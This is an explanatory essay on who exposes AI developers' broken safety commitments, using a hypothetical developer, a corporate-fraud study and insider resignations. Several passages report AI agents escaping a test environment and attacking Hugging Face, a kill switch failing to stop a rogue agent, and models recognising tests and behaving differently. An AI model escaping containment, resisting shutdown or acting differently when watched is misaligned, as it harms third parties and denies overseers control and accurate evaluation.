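# Who exposes broken AI safety promises: insiders, journalists, watchdog groups and outside researchers

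## What counts as a broken safety promise, and what it takes to notice one

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly promise to test a model before they release it, to protect it from theft, to publish what their tests found and, in the extreme case, to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. A safety commitment is a public statement that a developer will, or will not, do something for safety, and a breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment while it is in force. The companies hold most of the evidence about their conduct, so the public depends on whoever finds out and speaks. That may be an employee, a reporter, a nonprofit that follows company policies, a researcher who probes the model, a victim, a government or the developer itself.

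### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

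The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges by AI companies. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with help from outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and give users a way to recognise AI-made audio and images. The remaining pledges were to publish a report on each significant new model, prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

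It is hard to say what would break some of these commitments. For example, no particular act contradicts a pledge to "prioritize" research. The duty to publish a report is much easier to check, since the report either exists or does not, but it covers only public releases of models more powerful overall than any on the market when the companies signed. A company could use a strong model internally for months without having to publish a report. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), published the day the companies signed, noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

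The commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are more specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for each company to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. If it cannot stay below them, it must not develop or deploy the model, a pledge that the UK government put near the top of its press release. However, a company may change its approach if it gives its reasons in public, and it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The signatories also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but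 the commitments don't specify who would make that assessment.

Some companies had such frameworks before Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with published policies. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul text by the time of that count, so at least eight signatories had no published policy. Any that still had none when the French summit opened had missed the one Seoul pledge with a clear deadline.

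Developers also make single promises, such as spending a stated share of their computing power on safety research or letting a particular body test their models. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

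### What SB 53 changed

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a general consumer-protection claim. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

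The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. Another is its use of outside assessors, but the law does not require an outside audit. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to secure safety.

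Two further duties matter for detecting broken promises. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It must also publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The penalty for breaching any of these duties is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

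SB 53 may change. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The bill's sponsors were rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand.

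### Four things that reports run together, and a fifth

News stories tend to file everything under "broke its safety promise". An invented developer, Larkfield, helps to pull the cases apart.

An unmet pledge is a promise to do something or reach a target that the company does not keep. For example, Larkfield announces in spring that a fifth of its computing power will go to safety research by December, but in December the share is 4%. Whether any law applies depends on where the company made the promise. SB 53's duty to comply with the framework does not cover a promise that appeared only in a blog post. A pledge without a deadline is harder to judge, because the company can always say it is still working on it. The Bletchley testing promise partly had this problem.

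A company violates a rule when it has committed to a procedure and does not follow it. Larkfield's framework requires thirty days of outside testing for any model that could help a user make a biological weapon, and Larkfield releases such a model after nine. A large developer that does this now breaches California law as well as its own policy.

Suppose instead that Larkfield edits the framework first. A week before the release, it changes "thirty days" to "an appropriate period", and it again releases the model after nine days of testing. This is a weakened commitment rather than a breach, because the conduct no longer contradicts the promise, though the public is no better protected than in the first case. Some weakening is honest, because the science of testing models is young and the Seoul text expects policies to change. An outsider needs to know when the wording changed and whether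 the company gave its reasons. SB 53 helps, but it gives companies 30 days after a change to publish it, so for up to a month the framework on the website may not be the one the company is working from.

A misleading statement about compliance is one the company makes afterwards about what it did. For example, Larkfield tests for nine days and then writes in the system card (the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model) that outside testers completed the full evaluation. Such a statement often hides a violated rule, but it can be false even when no rule was broken. If the framework had set no testing period, Larkfield could have stopped after nine days without violating it, but a claim that testing lasted thirty days would still have been false.

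Whether a model causes an accident is a separate question from whether its developer broke a promise. Larkfield could run every test it promised, for the full thirty days, and the model could still do damage. It could also break its promise by skipping the tests, and no harm might follow. Under SB 53, too, failing to report a "critical safety incident" and failing to comply with one's own framework are separate grounds for a penalty.

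In practice, people argue about accidents and broken promises at once, as they have over the largest incident so far. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued in November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack foreseeable, which is a claim about an accident. It also makes claims about promises, alleging that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that it did not comply with its own internal policies. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB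 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both sides accept that the attack happened, but whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what exactly the company had said about its test environments and what its staff then did.

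### Why it matters whether anyone notices

Consider the incentive in narrow money terms. Breaking a promise brings a gain G, say from an earlier release. If the breach comes out, the company loses R in reputation and pays a fine F. With a probability p that it comes out, breaking the promise pays whenever

G > p × (R + F).

Suppose a three-week head start is worth $20 million to Larkfield, and being caught would cost it $100 million in lost reputation plus a $1 million fine. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost is about $10 million, so breaking the promise is profitable. It stops being profitable at a 30% chance, when the expected cost is about $30 million. Making the fine ten times larger while the chance stays at 10% would raise the expected cost only to about $11 million. These figures are invented except for the fine, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that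 SB 53 counts as large. If there is no chance of discovery, breaking the promise has no expected cost. Companies also keep promises for other reasons, including the convictions of the people who work there, so this calculation describes their incentive and doesn't predict what they will do. Undetectable breaches also disadvantage a company that keeps its word at some expense, because outsiders can't tell it from one that doesn't.

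### The steps of detection

A breach becomes public only if it leaves a trace, someone with access sees the trace, that person recognises that it contradicts a promise, someone verifies the breach, and someone publishes it. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of breaches would become public.

Many breaches are omissions, and a test that nobody ran leaves only a gap in a schedule. A breach can also go unrecognized when the engineer who sees the computing budget hasn't read the pledge about it and the policy analyst who knows the pledge hasn't seen the budget. Verification often depends on wording and scope, such as whether the model was powerful enough to count, whether an exception applied, and which version of the policy was in force. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports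 a dispute over the meaning of a phrase, in which the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, and OpenAI denies it. Even a verified breach may go unpublished, because insiders who speak may lose their careers, and SB 53's whistleblower section names authorities and company superiors as protected recipients, not the press.

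How easily someone can notice a broken promise depends largely on where the evidence is. Policy pages are public, so anyone who saved last month's copy can compare it with today's. System cards are public too, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the release of a new frontier model. Anyone with an account can also test whether a released model refuses requests as promised, though interpreting its behaviour takes skill. This public evidence works well for detecting weakened commitments, missing reports and safeguards that visibly fail.

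Outsiders have no direct way to check computing budgets, test schedules, monitoring logs or models in internal use. They can read in a system card that a test took place, but not whether it took nine days or thirty. For models used only internally, the law also limits what the public can see. SB 53's publication duty begins when a developer makes a model available to third parties for use. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 also does not require monitoring of models during training, a requirement OpenAI asked for in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Even a state government can struggle to get information from a developer. The California Attorney General's office says the full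 scope of OpenAI's incidents is unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

### Who found it, how late, and whether it was true

Suppose Larkfield releases its model on 1 March after the nine days of testing. In May a contractor tells a reporter, who confirms the story with a second source and publishes it on 1 June. A nonprofit then adds the case to its website. The contractor is the detector, the person or body whose action first begins to expose a breach. The reporter and the nonprofit are amplifiers, who spread or confirm what someone else found. If the reporter had discovered the breach alone from a court file, she would be the detector. The distinction matters for credit because readers remember the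 newspaper, and for policy because protecting newspapers does little for a contractor who is afraid to call one.

The detection lag is the time from the start of the breach to the first credible public report, which here is 92 days. It is measured from the breach rather than from the first suspicion, so it includes the weeks when the contractor hesitated.

A false alarm is a public claim of a breach that later evidence contradicts. A developer's denial alone does not make a claim a false alarm, and a claim can stay unresolved for years. Careful readers can also raise false alarms. If Larkfield had shortened its testing period on 20 February and published the change on 15 March, within the 30 days that SB 53 allows, its website would still have shown the old framework on 1 March. Someone who compared the 1 March release with that framework would have accused Larkfield of breaking a rule it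 had already dropped.

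## Who exposes corporate fraud: the evidence of Dyck, Morse and Zingales

Too few breaches of AI safety commitments are known, and too many of those are still in dispute, to show which detectors matter most. Corporate fraud has a longer record and is similar in that the company holds the evidence and gains by keeping it secret. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined who first exposed each of the large US frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. When the company did not come forward itself, auditors and the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), were together first in only about one case in six.

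### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 alleged frauds

American law firms file a class action, a suit on behalf of all shareholders, after almost any sharp fall in a share price. The three economists reasoned that the exposure of a serious fraud at a listed company would almost certainly lead to one, so they started from the 2,171 securities class actions in a Stanford database for those years. Such a list may include frivolous suits, and most of their filters are meant to remove them.

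The economists restricted the list to US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over misconduct by someone other than management, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 suits over optimistic statements made when the company could not have known that things would turn out badly.

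The remaining 216 are alleged frauds. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, and some of the cases may have been gross negligence or error. In the October 2009 manuscript, Dyck, Morse and Zingales accept this because they want to know how serious misconduct comes to light, and intent doesn't matter for that.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the authors independently recorded who had detected the fraud. A year later, the authors divided up the cases and coded them all again without looking at the first answers. They marked the cases where they were most confident as "smoking gun", and counting only those barely changes the results.

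Dyck, Morse and Zingales define the detector as whoever starts the chain of events that exposes a fraud. In the Enron case, the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because the scandal was already coming to light when she disclosed what she knew. Her disclosure still played an important part in drawing attention to it.

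A newspaper gets the credit only if its story attributes the information to nobody else, named or unnamed. If the article cites an anonymous employee, the employee is the detector. Dyck, Morse and Zingales admit that a case still counts as media if the reporter received a secret tip and left no sign of it in the article. This error can only understate employees' role. Of the 20 cases credited to the media, 13 have the smoking-gun mark, which for a press case means that the article shows the journalists making the discovery. If employees had secretly tipped off the reporters in the other seven, the employees' share would rise from 17% to about 22% and the media's would fall from 13% to about 9%.

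The treatment of short sellers is more debatable. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and so profits from bad news but has good reasons not to be seen spreading it. Dyck and colleagues therefore reassigned a case to short sellers whenever bets against the company in the three months before the revelation were more than three standard deviations above their level in the year before. This raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22. But some people may have bet against a company because they had heard what another detector was about to reveal.

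### Who found them

In 64 of the 216 cases, or 30%, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales set these aside because they can't see the frauds that boards stop before anyone outside hears of them. The figures usually quoted from the study are therefore percentages of the other 152 cases. In the weighted column, each case counts according to the settlements and fines that followed, with a cap on the largest.

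| Detector | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media, including academic publications | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
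| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

No group dominates. Employees exposed the most cases, but only six more than the media did. Small changes in method also shift the figures. In a 2007 working paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales put employees at 19%, industry regulators at 16% and auditors at 14%. I therefore wouldn't read much into the order of the top five.

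Weighting by size sharply raises the media's share, to 24%, because reporters go after large frauds at famous companies. All these shares cover only frauds that somebody caught, so they don't show how many each group missed. The same three economists later tried to estimate how many frauds nobody catches.

### Access and incentives

Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to access. Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers and SEC lawyers have to look for it. To test this, they listed ten kinds of possible detector for each case and examined which traits predicted the one that acted. Inside access raised the chance by 15 percentage points, a direct financial gain by 23 and a possible career benefit by 11.5. The effect of access disappears when the cases are weighted by size, presumably because a huge fraud justifies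 a long search. However, because they assigned the traits to whole groups, the test largely repeats what the table already shows.

Healthcare gives better evidence on whether financial rewards lead employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. This gap remains after controlling for whether an industry is regulated and how hierarchical its companies are, although the healthcare figure is based on only seven employee cases out of 17. The share of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare (37%) than in other industries (58%), which suggests that the rewards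 don't attract more baseless claims.

Three of the reward suits had paid out, at $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after years of waiting. Most employees got no such reward. In ten of the 27 employee cases, the employees stayed anonymous. Of those whose names came out, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Jim Alderson, who won the $70 million, lived in five towns over the next ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* and said he wouldn't speak out again. All of these employees had decided that speaking was worth it, so the harm that keeps others silent is probably greater.

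Auditors also have weak incentives to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 15% when someone else outside management exposed it.

Journalists who exposed fraud did better. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 17 reporters who broke fraud stories with 154 colleagues in similar posts, and conclude that the 17 were more likely to move to better jobs. But breaking a fraud story seems to have protected reporters from moving down more than it helped them move up. After three years, 24% of the 17 had been promoted, against 22% of their colleagues, while only 6% had moved down, against 26%.

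SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so the study's findings on an earlier law that did the same are relevant to AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, strengthened employees' protection against being fired for reporting suspect accounting. Employees exposed 18% of cases before the Act and 13% after it, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection had led more of them to come forward. They suggest that protecting an employee's current job does little to offset ostracism and a stalled career, and doesn't help at all if the company goes bankrupt.

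This null result is fragile. Only five employee cases came after the Act. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which lowered everyone else's. Without auditors, the employees' share falls only from 20% to 17%, and it rises when cases are weighted by size. The data are consistent with the protection doing nothing or helping a little.

### What the press adds

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, distinguishes newspapers' own investigations from their repetition of allegations by analysts, auditors and plaintiffs. He started with frauds that the SEC had confirmed and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier reports. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press reported the fraud before both the SEC and the company in 75 of 263 cases between 1987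 and 2002, or 29%. Most of those stories repeated other people's allegations, and original reporting accounted for just over 10% of all 263 cases.

That is close to the 9% in Dyck and colleagues' sample, where 20 of the 216 frauds were media cases. The two samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but neither sample supports the idea that reporters find most frauds.

Share prices fell by 12.6% on average when a story contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated earlier reports. In one of Miller's examples, Herb Greenberg, a *San Francisco Chronicle* columnist, noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He rang the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly winding down a line of business while telling investors how well it was doing.

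CJR took the results as evidence that business journalism performed poorly, but Miller stressed in Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* that the press produces original information at all, which many people had not expected. The data can't settle which reading is right, because nobody knows how many frauds there were to find and Miller did not count the stories that accused honest companies. The press may also have influenced which cases entered his sample, since an SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press.

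News coverage that repeats someone else's discovery can still affect what happens to a company. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, published a study showing that many firms had misreported when they granted stock options. The *Wall Street Journal* built a prize-winning series on his study (Tippie College of Business, 2021). *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) concludes that without the *Journal*'s coverage many of the firms would probably have faced no consequences.

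Watchers may also prevent misconduct that they would never have reported. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this using the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. They used penalties that 44 federal agencies had imposed on listed companies' local plants, shops and offices for offences ranging from unsafe workplaces to pollution. For each of 1,357 facilities in counties that lost a paper, they compared the three years before the closure with the three years after, then subtracted the change over the same period at facilities in places that lost no paper. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected both groups.

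After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. A declining local economy could in principle both close a newspaper and lead a factory to break the rules, and much of the paper is an attempt to rule that out. The effect is concentrated in counties with a single local newspaper and at larger, more visible companies, whereas a general decline should have affected all counties and companies. The effect also appears when the analysis is limited to closures that can be traced to the arrival of Craigslist, which took newspapers' classified advertising.

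The regressions use the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and the average facility has only 0.16 violations a year, so percentages such as 1.1% don't directly measure the growth in violations. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Heese and colleagues count only violations that an agency caught, so their estimate is probably too low. *When Spotlights Fade* (2025) reports a similar rise in misconduct among financial advisers after local papers close.

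When a newspaper closes, misconduct is less likely to come out, and some companies respond by committing more of it. A watchdog that publishes few scoops may therefore do more good than that number suggests, by deterring misconduct.

### From fraud to AI promises

All the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied were publicly traded. Among AI developers, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI is still private, so short sellers have no shares in it to bet against.

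A stock market listing brings in short sellers and class-action lawyers, but both depend on a fall in the share price. When a fraud came out, the price fell by about 20% on average within two days, because investors learned that the company was worth less than its accounts had claimed. News of a skipped safety test need not lower the price, and skipping the test may even bring in revenue sooner. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, based on the share count in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is less than a millionth of that. A short seller would gain only if the breach pointed to something costlier, such as a ban or the loss of big customers.

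Shareholders found 3% of the frauds, and at Anthropic they will have little say in what the company does. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, though staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. An employee who exposes a serious breach in those months may lower the value of shares they can't yet sell.

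Whistleblower rewards are harder to apply to broken AI safety promises than to healthcare fraud. The large payments in healthcare came from money that the government had lost and then recovered, but a broken testing promise usually costs the government nothing. SB 53 offers tipsters no share of its penalties. Even if it paid the False Claims Act's maximum of 30%, a tip would earn no more than $300,000 per violation, compared with tens of millions in the healthcare cases. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created rewards for tips to the SEC, but an AI employee could expect one only if the broken promise also broke securities law, for example by misleading investors.

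AI developers also have no equivalent of the mandatory auditor, and an evaluator that works at a developer's invitation can lose its access for exposing a problem, much as a whistleblowing auditor can lose a client. Auditors' share of fraud detections quadrupled after Sarbanes-Oxley, which moved the hiring of auditors from management to independent directors. Auditors' legal exposure grew in the same years, and the data can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the increase is some evidence that it matters who hires the auditor.

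Industry regulators found 13% of the frauds, often while inspecting something else. No agency yet inspects AI developers the way the Food and Drug Administration inspects drug makers. The developers themselves write the summaries of internal risks that California's Office of Emergency Services receives.

A deeper difference is that AI safety promises are vague. Accounting has detailed rules, and in 116 of the 216 fraud cases the company filed corrected accounts or referred to a restatement, which comes close to conceding that the old numbers were wrong. AI promises can rarely be judged so clearly. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise includes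 no time period or test, and the confidence it refers to is the company's own. Even an insider with every document might be unable to show that Anthropic had broken it.

Employees probably matter more for exposing broken AI promises than their 17% share of cases in the fraud study suggests, because many of the other groups that expose fraud are weak or missing in AI. But more than a third of the employee cases in that study depended on anonymity, and few people inside an AI developer see a test schedule or a monitoring log. If only eight people at Larkfield knew that testing had stopped after nine days, anonymity would not protect them well.

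Lie found the misdated options from public data, without help from the companies. Outside researchers checking promises about how a released AI model behaves have an advantage that fraud investigators lacked, because they can study the model itself, which provides far more information than a list of dates.

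## Insiders: what they know and what speaking costs them

Outside researchers can't tell from studying a released model whether an executive overruled the safety team before the launch. When a company breaks a promise about such decisions, or about schedules, budgets and logs that outsiders can't inspect, it is mostly up to insiders to expose it.

Even an insider may see only part of a breach. The contractor who ran Larkfield's tests, for instance, wasn't in the meeting where a manager might have approved an exception.

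### What each way of speaking can prove

Suppose the contractor works out that Larkfield broke its thirty-day testing rule. His least risky option is to complain to a manager or to the board. He can cite confidential documents in an internal complaint, but the public learns nothing from it. The complaint may matter later if the breach comes out and the company calls it an oversight, because a dated email would prove that somebody had warned the managers.

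The contractor can instead report to an authority such as California's Attorney General. The authority may get the best proof, because it can demand schedules and logs that he had no right to copy. But authorities often keep these reports confidential, and the public may hear nothing for years. British law calls a report that qualifies for legal protection a "protected disclosure".

An anonymous tip to a reporter can reach the public sooner. Readers can't judge the position or motives of a source they can't identify, so a tip proves little until the reporter has a document or a second source. Larkfield will also look for the source, starting with the few people who knew.

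A public resignation shows who is speaking and roughly what that person gave up. This is good evidence that the person is sincere, but not that the company broke a promise. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he didn't specify why he was leaving, so nobody could check the letter against anything Anthropic had promised.

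Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was more useful because it concerned a number that reporters could try to verify. Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. He said on leaving that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got its 20%, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

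An essay written after leaving a company can go into detail. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon, including at a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that Google then quietly signed. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Readers can't check what managers told Turner in private, and a private assurance isn't a safety commitment anyway, so he needs the published principles as well as his own account to show a breach.

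### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly," in a thread that drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon disclosed no breach. In the same interview, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it might do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

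He did report two observations that go beyond opinion. In his thread, as reproduced in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately", but he named none of them. He also reported that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently in tests, a developer could run every test it promised and learn little. But developers had already described this problem in their own system cards.

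Coxon's finances make him more believable. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright, and he left after four. He still owned OpenAI equity, which might in principle gain from damage to a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI later that autumn, was much better placed to notice a broken promise. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the preparedness framework (OpenAI's safety framework) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He would have been one of the people most likely to know if a system card had described a test that never took place.

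His essay in *The Atlantic* is mostly about culture. He argues that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems appear, while industries such as nuclear power build in redundancy beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Neither that article nor Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports him alleging a skipped test or a false system card. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training when it needs to.

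Robinson may have known of no breaches. Coming from him, that would be mild evidence that OpenAI's safety reports were accurate. Or he may have known of some but not felt free to describe them, because confidentiality duties usually continue after a person leaves. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A former employee under such an agreement can publish an opinion about culture much more safely than a test schedule.

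### Contracts that forbid criticism

Some contracts include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a worker or former worker to criticise the company, even by giving an opinion. From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing staff to accept one for life, along with a non-disclosure agreement, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* notes that for many of them this equity was the vast majority of their pay.

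Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement clause and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, about twice the largest fine that SB 53 now allows for a single violation. After Piper's reporting, OpenAI released most former staff from the clause. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

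The agreements discouraged everyone who signed from revealing breaches of safety commitments, though they didn't themselves contradict any particular commitment. They also help explain why the practice itself stayed hidden for about five years. Kokotajlo revealed it, which he could do only because he had turned down the money, and Piper publicized it.

A similar clause at Google DeepMind in Britain became public in October 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that she was barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just quit over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. Kirsch says he raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed.

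Publicity worked faster. Dozens of employees began discussing the clause on an internal messaging platform, and on 30 October, nine days after the two spoke out, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had dropped the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires. According to IBTimes UK, existing contracts did not change, so current staff have only an executive's word that they may criticise Google after leaving. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one of them told the *Washington Post* that the public often learns of harms only when insiders speak out.

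British law already overrides part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Kirsch says his agreement contained no exemption for such disclosures, so an employee who read only the contract wouldn't learn of this protection.

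Section 43J helps less with broken promises. Suppose Larkfield had a London office and an employee there revealed that the company had missed its computing target for safety research. Missing that target breaks no law by itself, and it would be hard to show that it endangered anyone's health, so the clause might still bind the employee. Even where the clause isn't binding, few people will challenge it in court against Google.

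### The firing of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been arguing inside the company for models whose reasoning people can read. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps staff catch misbehaviour. Some new designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Balesni had circulated a proposal that companies agree not to build designs that hide the reasoning.

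Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help it read the logs.

In September, after The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI began looking for a leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of passing secrets about model designs to Greenblatt. Security officers saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings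 and fired them.

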